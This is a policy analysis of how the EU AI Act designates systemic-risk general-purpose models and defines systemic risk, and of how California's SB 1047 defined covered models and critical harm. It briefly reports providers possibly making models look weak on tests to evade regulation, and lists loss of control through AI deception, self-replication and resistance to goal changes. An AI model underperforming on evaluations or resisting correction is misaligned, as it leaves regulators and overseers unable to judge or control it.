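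The number of models that pass depends heavily on the reference model. Nine of the 33 models matched or exceeded GPT-4o, but only two would have passed with OpenAI's o1-preview as the cut-off. The study describes GPT-4o as too weak a reference by July 2025 and recommends updating the benchmarks and thresholds every six months. Such updates would fit the Act's relative definition of high-impact capabilities.

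The ranking changed little when random noise was added to the scores and when benchmarks were removed one at a time. This is reassuring about the ranking as a whole, but offers less reassurance about a model near the cut-off. Mistral Large scored 0.94, just below GPT-4o, and would have ranked above it with two more percentage points on GPQA-diamond, the science test.

A faulty test can cause much larger errors. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, came third from last because it kept running out of tokens before it submitted an answer. The paper acknowledges this failure and calls its table a proof of concept. A regulator that relied on the table would have dismissed R1 because of the test's settings.

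Providers might also deliberately make a model look weak to avoid regulation. Hobbhahn and colleagues would forbid training on the test questions and let the regulator's result override the provider's if the regulator got substantially better performance with the same method. They also expect companies to avoid low scores because low scores put off customers. That deterrent seems weaker for a company that can advertise its results on other tests.

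### Measuring reach

Annex XIII measures a model's reach by accounts and availability. *General-Purpose AI Model Reach as a Criterion for Systemic Risk* (Röttger, Hovy and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes counting the people who actually use a model. The count would include someone who types a question into a chatbot but not someone who reads an article the chatbot wrote. The paper excludes such indirect exposure because otherwise the major models would reach almost every internet user.

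Under their proposal, companies that offer access to models would report monthly figures for each one:

- registered users who send more than a set number of requests through an app or website
- internet addresses that do the same without registering
- customers who use the model through an API, a connection that lets other software call it

The authorities would add up the figures from all the companies offering the same model. They would need both app and API figures because one API customer might run an app with a million users. Some people would be counted twice, but the paper predicts that the effect would be negligible. It rejects download counts because they don't show how many people use a model, and surveys because many people don't know which model they are using.

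Röttger and colleagues expect companies with a few thousand users to have to report, which would cover hundreds of companies. Reach would count toward systemic risk only when a model had millions of users. That threshold is far above the annex's 10,000 business users, though the figures aren't directly comparable because one business may have thousands of employees. They would collect data for several months before setting the thresholds, and they leave open whether the Act allows the Commission to require these reports.

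The danger described in the paper is bias. If a popular chatbot consistently slants its answers on a political question, the effect on each user may be slight but the effect on public opinion could be large, even if the chatbot lacks frontier capabilities. According to the paper, reach alone can't plausibly cause a catastrophe, but its harms are almost certainly occurring already.

Designation might be a poor remedy for such harms because, for example, protecting a model's parameters from theft does nothing about political bias. Röttger and colleagues found that the third draft of the EU's code of practice for these providers focused on frontier capabilities, although most of its commitments were general enough to cover bias too.

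It is also unclear whether reach alone can justify designation. Recital 111 suggests that it can, by treating significant impact due to reach as an alternative to high-impact capabilities. But when the Commission explains how providers can rebut the 10^25 presumption, it reasons that a model without high-impact capabilities can't present systemic risk. If so, a widely used model without those capabilities could meet the reach criterion and still fall outside the systemic-risk category. The Commission would be safer using reach as supporting evidence for designating a model that is also fairly capable.

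### Deciding whether a model is general-purpose

The Commission can designate only a general-purpose model, so a borderline case might depend on whether the model is general-purpose. *A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) offers an alternative to the 10^23 FLOP rule of thumb for deciding this. It draws on theories of human intelligence to identify 14 cognitive abilities and reduces them to four domains: attention and search; comprehension and expression; learning and abstraction; and quantitative and logical reasoning.

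Burden and colleagues rate how demanding each test question is to find the level of difficulty a model can handle in each domain. They then compare the results with human performance and combine the domains into one measure of generality. They don't set a pass mark, and they show that the averaging method affects the outcome.

For example, a model that scores 0.9 in three domains and 0.1 in the fourth has an ordinary average of 0.7, a geometric mean of about 0.52 and a harmonic mean of 0.3. With a pass mark of 0.5, the model is general-purpose under the first two methods but not the third. The harmonic mean penalizes a single severe weakness most heavily, which suits a definition based on a "wide range" of tasks. But it might also exclude a model that is dangerous in the other three domains.

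### Predictability and the record so far

Although a provider can calculate whether its model exceeds 10^25 FLOP, it has no formula for predicting whether the Commission will designate the model. According to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*, companies have argued that technical distinctions in the rules, including systemic-risk classification, remain hard to interpret. A small developer might reasonably want to know before training a model whether it will need a team to assess systemic risks.

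One argument against a fixed threshold is that it would leave out some models that matter. A summary of LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) lists efficiency gains, distillation and reinforcement learning as developments that undermine compute thresholds. The European Commission has acknowledged that models below the threshold may pose systemic risks through their reach, scalability or "scaffolding", the software that helps a model use tools and work through long tasks. If the annex had strict cut-offs, developers could also design models to stay just under them.

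The complaint is also weaker because a provider whose model is below 10^25 FLOP isn't expected to comply with the systemic-risk obligations until the Commission designates the model. The provider can't be sure of its future costs, but it shouldn't be fined for failing to predict the designation. The drawback for the public is that a designation may come after millions of people have started using the model. If the developer has released the model's parameters openly, the Commission can't get them back.

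The Commission could make designation more predictable without giving up its discretion. It could publish example cases, say which criteria usually matter most, or adopt a delegated act with benchmark scores that would prompt a review. None of this seems imminent. In February, *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that an internal document had moved the designation criteria down the Commission's list of priorities for the year.

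A lack of capacity at the AI Office may be part of the problem. In April 2026, Bertuzzi reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that tens of models were likely to pass the compute threshold in the coming months. The office could receive a notification and perhaps an attempt at rebuttal for each one, leaving it less time to look for capable models below the threshold. According to CADE, the office has also preferred technical discussions with companies to using its formal powers, so it may persuade some providers to take precautions without designating their models.

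As of October 2026, the Commission has not officially confirmed designating any model under Annex XIII. The answer on classification in its FAQ describes the power but gives no example of its use, and there is no confirmed public list under Article 52(6) that would settle the matter. The argument that open criteria catch models a compute threshold misses is convincing in principle, but no confirmed case supports it yet.

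## EU AI Act: what counts as a systemic risk

The provider of a systemic-risk model must identify and reduce the model's systemic risks. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and significantly affects the Union market. That effect must come from the models' reach or from their negative effects on fundamental rights, safety, public health, public security or society in general. The risk must also be able to spread at scale across the value chain, meaning the companies that build on a model and sell the results.

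Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, trace the term "systemic risk" to financial regulation, where it refers to losses that pass from one institution to the next until the whole system is in danger. The AI Act doesn't require a chain of failures, so a single attack with a weapon that a model helped to design could count.

### "Specific to" high-impact capabilities

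This phrase is the hardest to interpret, and Hacker and colleagues consider three readings. The first covers only risks that the most advanced models alone present. Almost nothing would then qualify, since older models can already give some help with cyberattacks or disinformation. The second covers risks that are significantly greater in the most advanced models than in weaker ones. The third covers any risk arising from abilities that the most advanced models have, including ordinary ones such as writing text.

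Hacker and colleagues would prefer the last and widest reading, but conclude that the comparison of risk levels fits the law best. Article 3(2) defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, so risk is a matter of degree. For example, an old model that recites textbook biology and a new one that can troubleshoot a novice's failed experiments both pose some biological risk, but the new model poses much more, and that increase makes the risk specific to its capabilities.

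On this reading, a risk that is equally large in every model doesn't count. Image models well behind the frontier already produce fake nude pictures of real people. If the leading models don't make this worse, the harm isn't a systemic risk under the Act, however many victims there are. A risk could also stop meeting the definition over time. If ordinary models were as good as the best ones at breaking into computer networks by 2028, the danger would no longer be specific to the frontier, even though attackers would have more models to choose from.

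### Impact, reach and spread

"Significant impact on the Union market" sounds like a test of economic damage. The EU adopted these rules under its treaty power to harmonize the internal market, which may explain the wording. But the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, has the same legal basis, and its systemic-risk rules don't require a significant impact on the market.

Hacker and colleagues argue for a broader reading in which fundamental rights are part of the legal order that makes up the market, though they concede that the text doesn't settle the point. Requiring an effect on the market may not exclude much in practice. A pandemic would close businesses across Europe, and biased hiring software keeps employers from finding the best workers. Harm to democratic debate is harder to describe as a market effect.

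A risk can qualify through either its reach or its negative effects, so it could qualify through reach without affecting any of the listed interests. It would still have to involve some harm, because the Act's definition of risk requires it. An example might be thousands of companies losing a service at once because they all depend on the same model.

The negative effects can be "actual or reasonably foreseeable", and the Act sets no minimum probability. Elsewhere in Article 3, the Act defines reasonably foreseeable misuse of an AI system to include uses that the provider didn't intend. A provider therefore probably couldn't dismiss the risk of weapons development by pointing out that its terms of service forbid it.

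The last condition, that a risk can spread across the value chain, fits some harms better than others. If a model underestimates women's qualifications, every recruitment tool built on it may do the same. The condition applies less clearly to a terrorist who gets help directly from the developer's own chatbot. The help could be available through many products, but the resulting attack wouldn't spread through them.

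Article 3(65) indicates the size of a systemic risk only with the words "significant" and "at scale", whereas the harm definitions in the state laws specify numbers of deaths and sums of money. The Act's definition of a serious incident, which determines what providers must report, is more concrete and has a much lower threshold. One death is enough, as is serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment.

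### Is the definition circular?

Lee and Chaudhry (2024), in *Obligations for general-purpose AI models*, write that the definition "appears circular" at first glance. A model belongs in the systemic-risk category if it has high-impact capabilities, and a systemic risk is a risk specific to high-impact capabilities. But the Act defines those capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, without mentioning risk. A provider can therefore start with benchmark results or a count of operations, without first having to identify a systemic risk.

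The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk has little effect on which models are classified as systemic-risk models, because Article 51 classifies models by their capabilities or impact. Hacker and colleagues argue that a model must also present a systemic risk as defined in Article 3(65), because otherwise the category would include a model with near-perfect safeguards.

The Act's text does not support this argument. Article 51 has no such requirement, and recital 111 treats a model with high-impact capabilities as presenting systemic risks. The Commission also does not let providers rely on safeguards to leave the category. The argument is stronger for a provider trying to rebut its model's classification.

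The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) matters mainly once a model is in the category. Of the four additional duties that Lee and Chaudhry list, only model testing and the assessment and mitigation of systemic risks depend on it. The incident reporting and cybersecurity duties apply whatever the provider concludes about the model's systemic risks. If a provider read the definition very narrowly, its model would remain in the category, but the provider would have few risks to assess.

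### What recital 110 adds

The European Commission's *Recital 110* page gives the legislators' open-ended list of systemic risks, which includes major accidents, disruption of critical sectors, harm to democratic processes and the spread of illegal, false or discriminatory content. It also includes concerns from international work on AI safety, such as weapons, cyberattacks, models that copy themselves, harmful bias and threats to privacy.

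One of the recital's examples is a chain reaction that could affect "an entire city, an entire domain activity or an entire community". This is the closest the recital comes to a measure of size, but as an example it doesn't set a minimum. The recital states that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach, which supports reading "specific" as a matter of degree. Other influences it lists include the model's autonomy, its access to tools and how easily someone could remove its safeguards.

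### The Code of Practice

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out a procedure for providers, which the recital lacks. A provider that follows the chapter must always assess four specified risks.

| Specified risk | What it covers | How it might arise |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Enabling attacks or accidents | The model makes weapons significantly easier to develop or obtain, or significantly more harmful |
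| Loss of control | People losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model | Deception, self-replication or resistance to having its goals changed |
| Cyber offense | Enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks | Automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws |
| Harmful manipulation | Strategically distorting the beliefs or behavior of large populations or high-stakes decision-makers | Personalized persuasion or deception, especially over long conversations |

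None of these has a numerical threshold either. Loss of control, unlike its counterpart in the state laws, doesn't require a further injury or loss.

The provider must also look for other systemic risks. It starts by compiling a list from five broad types, which match the interests protected by Article 3(65). Samwald and colleagues tell it to draw on examples that include discrimination, loss of privacy, environmental damage, sexual images made without consent, concentration of power and harm to "non-human welfare". When compiling the list, the provider must consider past incidents, information about similar models and anything relevant that the AI Office or the scientific panel has communicated.

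The provider then examines the nature and sources of each risk. Three characteristics are essential, and they repeat the statutory conditions: the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the market, and can spread across the value chain. Six others contribute, such as how fast the harm could occur, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether it could set off further harms. Possible sources include model capabilities, such as long-term planning, and tendencies, such as discriminatory bias or inventing facts. The provider then decides which risks are systemic, and must develop scenarios for each of these and analyze them further.

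Suppose a provider finds that its new model favors men when ranking job applicants. The provider puts discrimination on its initial list of risks because it is one of the Code's examples. It then finds the same bias in all the older models it checks. It could conclude that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities and stop assessing it. It couldn't do that for biological weapons, because the Code already classifies that risk as systemic.

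### Legal force and signatories

The Code is voluntary, and the Act imposes the same duties on providers whether or not they sign it. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to demonstrate compliance, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Signatories get a lighter administrative burden and more legal certainty, while other providers must show compliance by other means.

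Adherence to the Code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance" with the Act, as the Code states in its first objective. Hacker and colleagues therefore overstate its effect when they describe signatories as benefiting from a presumption of conformity. Where the Code's appendix on systemic risks is unclear, signatories must interpret it in light of the Act's definitions. A provider that follows the Code carefully is in a strong position, but the Commission could still find that it overlooked a risk covered by Article 3(65).

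Meta declined to sign any of the Code, as Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*. Elon Musk's xAI signed the Safety and Security chapter but not the chapters on transparency and copyright. In September 2026, the European Commission listed 21 other signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. The Chinese developers Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek weren't on the list, though their absence doesn't prove they refused. Many signatories have no model in the systemic-risk category, so the number of signatories is a poor measure of the Safety and Security chapter's reach.

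### The place of fundamental rights

The Code's negotiators disagreed over whether to focus on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as discrimination. In an early draft of their paper, Hacker and colleagues report that large US technology companies and groups worried about human extinction both wanted to focus on the extreme dangers. In the resulting compromise, fundamental rights are one of the five types of risk but appear among the four specified risks only in a brief mention under manipulation.

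Hacker and colleagues call this a significant gap. They doubt that providers or the AI Office will give much attention to risks covered only by the open-ended procedure, and they argue that large-scale discrimination and misinformation could do damage comparable to that of the specified risks.

One reply is that the Code does include these harms. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by ALLAI, a Dutch organization that promotes responsible AI, describes risk identification as covering all five types, with "particular attention" to the four. The Commission may see it similarly. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) lists threats to fundamental rights alongside cybersecurity, manipulation and loss of control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address. But neither document addresses the worry about what providers will do with a risk they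 can screen out.

The Act itself provides a better defense of the Code. Software was biased long before today's general-purpose models, so it is hard to call bias specific to frontier models. Hacker and colleagues review mixed evidence on this point. Training can reduce some explicit biases in larger models, but implicit bias seems to grow with size in some model families. They conclude that large-scale discrimination still qualifies as a systemic risk, partly because the most advanced models have more users. Having more users makes the harm larger, but it doesn't quite show that advanced capabilities cause it.

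Invented facts are even harder to classify as a systemic risk. Hacker and colleagues cite a 2024 study that found hallucination rates of 40% for GPT-3.5 and 29% for the more advanced GPT-4. If newer models make fewer errors, the risk seems to fall as models become more capable. It might still rise overall if the remaining errors are more convincing and people check them less, but a provider would need evidence of that.

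Only an amendment to the Act can remove the specificity requirement, so the Code could not. But the Code could have included discrimination in its list of specified risks, since recital 110 explicitly names it. Article 3(65) of the Act also protects fundamental rights, and that protection would have very little effect if "specific" excluded nearly every familiar violation of them.

Another reply is that bias belongs under the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which cover uses such as hiring. In their draft, Hacker and colleagues expect the Commission to prefer that route at first. But those rules don't apply until December 2027, and they don't cover many ordinary chatbots.

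### Breadth and uncertainty

Companies, by contrast, complain that the more kinds of harm the term covers, the harder it is to predict what compliance will cost. For example, the Code includes concentration of power among the risks providers should consider, but it has no measure for deciding when a model contributes enough to make that risk systemic.

Some academics share this concern. Hacker and colleagues describe an argument by Loi, Fabbri and Ferrario that engineers, lawyers and social scientists can each use legitimate methods to identify systemic risks and reach incompatible answers, and that a regulator has no principled way to choose between them. Hacker and colleagues also cite Palumbo's constitutional objection that such a vague term delegates a great deal of political discretion.

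The Commission argues that the Code reduces this uncertainty. In IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*, Commissioner Henna Virkkunen describes it as co-designed by "AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs". The four specified risks give companies a definite place to start, but the open-ended part remains as broad as the Act. A company that doesn't sign because the rules are too uncertain also gives up the extra legal certainty that signatories get.

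Bertuzzi reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies could refuse, as Meta did, but they were under some pressure to join because observers expected signatories to face less scrutiny and smaller fines.

Hacker and colleagues propose amending the Act so that the definition of systemic risk doesn't depend on which models' providers must assess it. The Act could still limit the duties to the most capable models for practical reasons, without implying that weaker ones can't cause systemic harm. Providers of the most capable models would then have to assess discrimination even if older models were just as biased. This would close most of the gap in fundamental rights protection, but companies would have more harms to assess and more reason to complain that the list is too broad.

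## California's SB 1047: covered models and critical harm

Under SB 1047, a "covered model" had to exceed both a compute threshold and a cost threshold, and most kinds of "critical harm" had a minimum size. Legislators settled on these definitions after six months of amendments that dropped a capability test and added the cost threshold.

### Which models the bill covered

Under the final text, which the California Legislature passed in late August 2024, a model was covered if its training took more than 10^26 operations and used more than $100 million worth of computing. The developer would estimate that cost from the average market price of cloud computing when training began, so a company that owned its chips would count what it would have paid to rent them. Salaries and the price of data would not count.

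The definition applied to any "artificial intelligence model", whereas the EU AI Act requires a systemic-risk model to be general-purpose. A weather-forecasting model above both thresholds would have been a covered model in California but could not be a systemic-risk model in the EU.

The effect of the cost threshold depends on the price of computing. At the speed the European Commission assumes for an Nvidia H100 chip in its worked example, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 56 million chip-hours. If renting a chip costs $2 an hour, the run costs $112 million and the bill applies. At $1.50 an hour, the same run costs $84 million and the bill doesn't apply, although the resulting model is just as capable.

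A company could also create a covered model by fine-tuning an existing one, if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. The company then took on a developer's duties for the new model.

Lesser changes produced a "covered model derivative", for which the original developer remained responsible. This category included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and copies modified without fine-tuning. The wording on fine-tuned copies seems to contain a drafting error. It counted such a copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 was neither a covered model nor a derivative.

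The June version of this clause had no cost condition, so a later amendment may have created the gap by accident. The gap might not have mattered much, because the original developer still had to take reasonable care that its own model didn't enable a disaster, and its testing had to address what others could do to the model after training.

### A compute threshold that the state could revise

The bill required California's Government Operations Agency to update both compute thresholds by January 2027 and every year after that. The revised definition of a covered model had to reflect technical developments and apply to models that posed a significant risk of critical harm. A new nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve each change. If the agency didn't update the thresholds, the original ones stayed in force.

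The agency could not change the $100 million cost threshold, which rose only with inflation. This limited the effect of lowering the compute threshold. At $2 an hour, $100 million buys about 8.9 × 10^25 operations, so even if the agency had lowered the compute threshold to 10^25, the only additional models covered would have been those trained with between 8.9 × 10^25 and 10^26 operations. As computing got cheaper, $100 million would buy more of it, and the effective compute threshold would rise automatically.

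The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection anticipated part of this problem in *SB 1047* (2024), its analysis for a June hearing. The committee thought a model trained with 10^25 operations might one day be capable of causing a critical harm, and that the definition would then need an update. It also acknowledged that legislators might have to change the cost threshold if the cost of a dangerous 10^26 model fell below $100 million. But a 10^25 model would cost only about $11 million at the same $2 price, so the agency couldn't have brought that model under the definition either.

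### The four kinds of critical harm

| Kind of harm | How it had to come about | Minimum size |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon | Someone creates or uses the weapon | Mass casualties |
| Cyberattack on critical infrastructure | The model conducts the attack or gives precise instructions for it | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage |
| Autonomous conduct | The model acts with limited human oversight, causes death, great bodily injury or property loss, and does something that would be a serious enough crime if a human did it | Mass casualties or $500 million in damage |
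| Other grave harms to public safety and security | Not specified | Severity comparable to the other three |

The bill did not specify how many casualties counted as "mass" casualties, whereas California's 2025 law sets a number. The open-ended fourth category was also vague, because a developer would have to judge whether an unlisted harm was comparable to one the bill had not defined.

When a model acted autonomously, the final text counted its conduct toward critical harm only if it amounted to a crime that requires intent, recklessness or gross negligence, or to soliciting or aiding such a crime. The first draft had counted any violation of California's Penal Code. Because a model has no legally recognized state of mind, the bill classified its conduct by the crime it would have been if a person had done the same thing.

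The Future of Life Institute, which supported the bill, objected that the $500 million figure was remarkably high and very hard to assess in preliminary testing, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing. The point about measurement is a good one, because a tester can check whether a model can break into a simulated power grid, but the damage from a real attack depends on which grid is hit and how long the outage lasts.

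The institute also asked why weapons counted only if they caused mass casualties. A radiological device that closed a port for a year might kill few people and still cost billions. For cyberattacks and autonomous conduct, legislators kept the $500 million damage threshold and added mass casualties as an alternative. They didn't add property damage to the weapons category, so the port closure would have had to qualify as another grave harm.

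### "Caused or materially enabled"

A harm counted as critical only if a covered model or a derivative "caused or materially enabled" it. "Caused" covers damage the model does itself, and "materially enabled" covers damage people do with its help. The June version had "caused or enabled". The bill doesn't define "materially", but the word presumably ruled out trivial assistance, such as correcting the spelling in an attacker's emails.

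One of the three exclusions from critical harm covered harms caused by information that an ordinary person could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. For example, harm from an attack wouldn't count if the attacker used a
passage that the model had repeated from a chemistry textbook. It probably would count if the model had worked out why a particular novice's experiments kept failing, since no textbook contains that answer.

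Earlier drafts excluded more harms, counting only those that would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection objected that this might excuse the maker of a robot that went on a stabbing spree, because the maker could just as easily have picked up a knife. It proposed an exclusion limited to publicly accessible information, but called this solution imperfect, in part because the information online might itself have come from another advanced AI model. The final wording, "from sources other than a covered model", partly addresses this problem.

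A commenter on *Guide to SB 1047*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wanted to exempt anything a human expert could find out, reasoning that people can already write computer viruses, so models should be allowed to as well. This exemption would have excluded from the bill one of the main dangers it was about, a model that gives everyone an expert's knowledge of pathogens. The bill still covered that danger because it referred to an "ordinary person" instead of an expert.

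The bill also excluded harm from a covered model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute to the software's ability to do that harm. For example, this would exclude harm from a hacking tool that used a covered model only to translate its menus. The final exclusion was for harms that the developer's creation, storage, use or release of the model didn't cause or materially enable.

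### What the drafts removed

| Version | Covered model | When fine-tuning created a new model | Term for the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Introduced, 7 February 2024 | More than 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar expected performance | No threshold | Hazardous capability |
| Amended, 5 June | More than 10^26 operations and $100 million | Above 25% of the original model's compute | Hazardous capability |
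| Committee proposal, 18 June | Same, with revisable compute thresholds | From 3 × 10^25 operations | Critical harm |
| Final, August | Same | From 3 × 10^25 operations and above $10 million | Critical harm |

As introduced by Senator Scott Wiener, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined covered models by performance as well as compute. It also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform about as well on common benchmarks as one trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. A model that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability qualified as well.

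This clause was meant to keep the law up to date as developers learned to get better performance from the same amount of compute. It would have covered many efficient models that a compute threshold alone misses.

The meaning of the standard was unclear. Wiener argued that the largest models so far had used only about 10^25 operations. Developers would have had to compare their models with the performance of a 2024 model that apparently didn't exist. The Senate Judiciary Committee also asked who would decide which benchmarks counted. The California Chamber of Commerce, writing for a coalition of trade associations, complained that there was little certainty about what the threshold would mean in practice.

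Small developers had a further reason to worry because the standard was fixed at a 2024 level of performance, which would cost less to reach each year. A startup that reached it in 2027 with a $5 million training run would have had the same duties as Google, including a written safety protocol and annual certification, and might not have learned this until it saw its benchmark results.

The duties for covered models were especially difficult for open-source developers, who release their models' parameters for anyone to download and can't shut down copies on other people's computers. The February text required the ability to shut down a model "including all copies and derivative models" on computers in the possession of "a person", without saying which person. A small open-source team could therefore have built a model on a modest budget, found that its performance made it a covered model,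 and been unable to comply.

In the June draft, the California Legislature removed the benchmark clause and added the $100 million threshold. A developer knows its budget before it starts, so a startup could tell that the bill didn't apply to it without arguing about benchmarks. The Assembly committee stressed that only new legislation could change the figure, to reassure startups that a regulator wouldn't later extend the bill to them. *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, on the supporters' campaign site, told the vast majority of startups that they would have little or no new duties.

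Because SB 1047 covered only models above a training-cost threshold, a model that was cheap to train could be as capable as any in the world and still fall outside the bill.

### From hazardous capability to critical harm

The term "hazardous capability" stayed in the bill longer than the benchmark clause. It meant a covered model's ability to help someone cause one of the listed harms, even if that ability appeared only after outside experts had fine-tuned the model to bring it out. The term determined what developers of covered models had to test for and guard against, not which models the bill covered.

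The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection presented the switch to "critical harm" as a simplification, since the earlier definition of that term had only referred to the list of harms under "hazardous capability". The change moved the emphasis from what a model could do to the risk that it would do harm. A model that could design a pathogen but refused every request to do so would have had a hazardous capability under the old wording. Under the new wording, its developer could argue that the remaining risk was reasonable. Under the final text, developers were to take safeguards into account in testing "as appropriate".

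The bill still required developers to assess capability before releasing a covered model, by considering whether the model was "reasonably capable" of causing or materially enabling a critical harm.

The same committee removed a provision from earlier drafts that let developers avoid most of the duties by certifying that their model had no hazardous capability. The Chamber of Commerce called this a catch-22 because developers had to decide before training, when there was no model to test. The Senate committee had replied that developers who couldn't yet rule out the danger could still train the model if they took precautions. By 5 June, the bill had made the certification optional.

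The Assembly committee removed the exemption for some models above the size threshold. It argued that the bill rested on the idea that models above a certain size are inherently risky, so exempting some of them made little sense. Under the final SB 1047, the developer of a very large model with little capability had no argument equivalent to the one available in the EU, where a provider can try to rebut the presumption that comes with high compute.

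### Objections to the definition

Governor Newsom objected mainly to how the bill selected models. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he asked whether regulation should depend on the cost and amount of computation or on a system's actual risks. He warned that focusing on the largest and most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous.

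The bill's supporters could answer that its harm definition already named the dangerous uses. The Assembly committee described the release ban as applying "only in extreme cases" of unreasonable risk of mass casualties or massive economic damage. This is a good reply to the objection that the bill would have banned ordinary models for being large, but not to the complaint that it missed dangerous small ones. A harm was "critical" only if a covered model or its derivative caused or enabled it, so the bill excluded a cheap model that could design pathogens, even if the text clearly described the resulting attack.

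Only the whistleblower provision extended beyond covered models. It would have protected an employee of a covered-model developer who reported that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if it was "not a covered model". This is hard to reconcile with the bill's definition of critical harm, which was tied to covered models, and the protection would not have applied to employees of a company that had no covered model.

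Wiener had a better defense of the threshold, which the Senate Judiciary Committee quoted. He argued that average performance rises predictably with compute, though performance on any particular task is harder to predict. He also argued that existing models showed warning signs but not yet hazardous capabilities, and that the next generation would be larger than any yet tested. On this argument, reaching 10^26 operations was a reason to check whether a model was dangerous.

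That argument also exposes a difficulty in Newsom's alternative: regulating by actual risk requires someone to measure the risk, and a law still has to say who must measure it. Newsom didn't propose a test for this. The benchmark clause had been an attempt at one, but even that would have missed a small model that was excellent at biology and poor at everything else. Later evidence bears on the separate question of whether his claim about small models was true. The claim was a sound objection to the definition, but Newsom gave it as a reason to veto the bill, when the obvious remedy was to cover more models.

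In his veto message, Governor Newsom also complained that the bill ignored whether a system worked in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" if a large system performed them. He was partly right, since the developer of a large model that only suggested recipes would still have needed a safety protocol and an annual audit. But a model that suggests recipes to one customer could help another with virology, so the developer couldn't assess its risks by looking only at the recipes. Deployment matters more for harms such as biased hiring, which SB 1047 didn't try to address.

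The Chamber of Commerce had made a similar complaint in April, calling the definition "simultaneously overly broad and too narrow". A definition can be both, but fixing one problem tends to make the other worse. A wider definition would have covered more of the smaller companies that the Chamber wanted to protect.

A few opponents rejected the definition of critical harm. The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, called the feared harms speculative fiction with no basis in reality. The Senate committee pointed out that leading researchers and the heads of several AI companies had publicly warned of much worse harms. Those warnings made it hard to dismiss testing for the harms as absurd, though they don't prove that the harms are likely.

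### Objections to the duties and liability

Many of the open-source community's complaints, including the one about shutdown, would have remained under any definition of a covered model. The Chamber of Commerce argued that developers would have to build in a shutdown capability and might be liable for uses they couldn't control. The Assembly committee could respond without changing the definition. It limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives that the developer itself controlled, and assured open-source users that their downloads wouldn't contain a kill switch.

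Responsibility for modified models was harder to settle. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that a developer could guarantee that its model would stay safe if someone fine-tuned it with up to nearly a third of the original compute. The committee cited leaked and possibly unreliable figures that put GPT-4's training data at 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI reported that a model's behavior began to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth of that amount.

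A lower fine-tuning threshold would have shifted responsibility to the person modifying the model, but it could also have made hobbyists regulated developers. The fixed threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations replaced a test set at 25% of the original model's training compute. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, 25% is 2.5 × 10^26, while the fixed threshold is only 3%. Companies modifying very large models would therefore have become responsible for them after much less additional training. The European Commission later addressed the same problem with a relative threshold, one third of the original model's training compute.

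The Chamber of Commerce wanted the user who intended the harm to be liable. The definition of critical harm is hardest to separate from liability here, because the phrase "materially enabled" extended the developer's duties to attacks by users. If legislators had kept only "caused", a developer would have had no duty to consider a terrorist who used its model for advice. That would have removed most of the weapons category, so the Chamber was objecting to one of the bill's main purposes.

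The final text required developers to take reasonable care and didn't make them liable for every such attack. The quality of a developer's safety protocol was relevant to whether it had taken that care. Civil penalties for safety violations applied only if the violation caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent threat to public safety. Penalties could reach 10% of the cost of the model's training compute for a first violation and 30% for later ones. For a model whose training compute cost $100 million, those limits would be $10 million and $30 million. The state could also seek damages and court orders.

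The blogger thezvi, who supported the bill, wrote in *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047* that the required safeguards mostly amounted to having a policy, disclosing it and following it. That is a fair summary of much of the bill, but it understates the audits and the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. On their campaign site, the bill's supporters told open-source developers that they could release any covered model if they tested it and reasonably concluded that it lacked specific, highly hazardous capabilities. This assurance did not cover developers that found such a capability. Safeguards might make the risk acceptable while the model stayed on the company's servers, but users could remove them from a downloaded copy.

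The cost threshold couldn't settle this dispute, because a startup or university laboratory that never trained a covered model might still depend on one that a large company had released. If the company stopped releasing the model's parameters for fear of liability, the startup or laboratory would lose access even though it had no duties under the bill.

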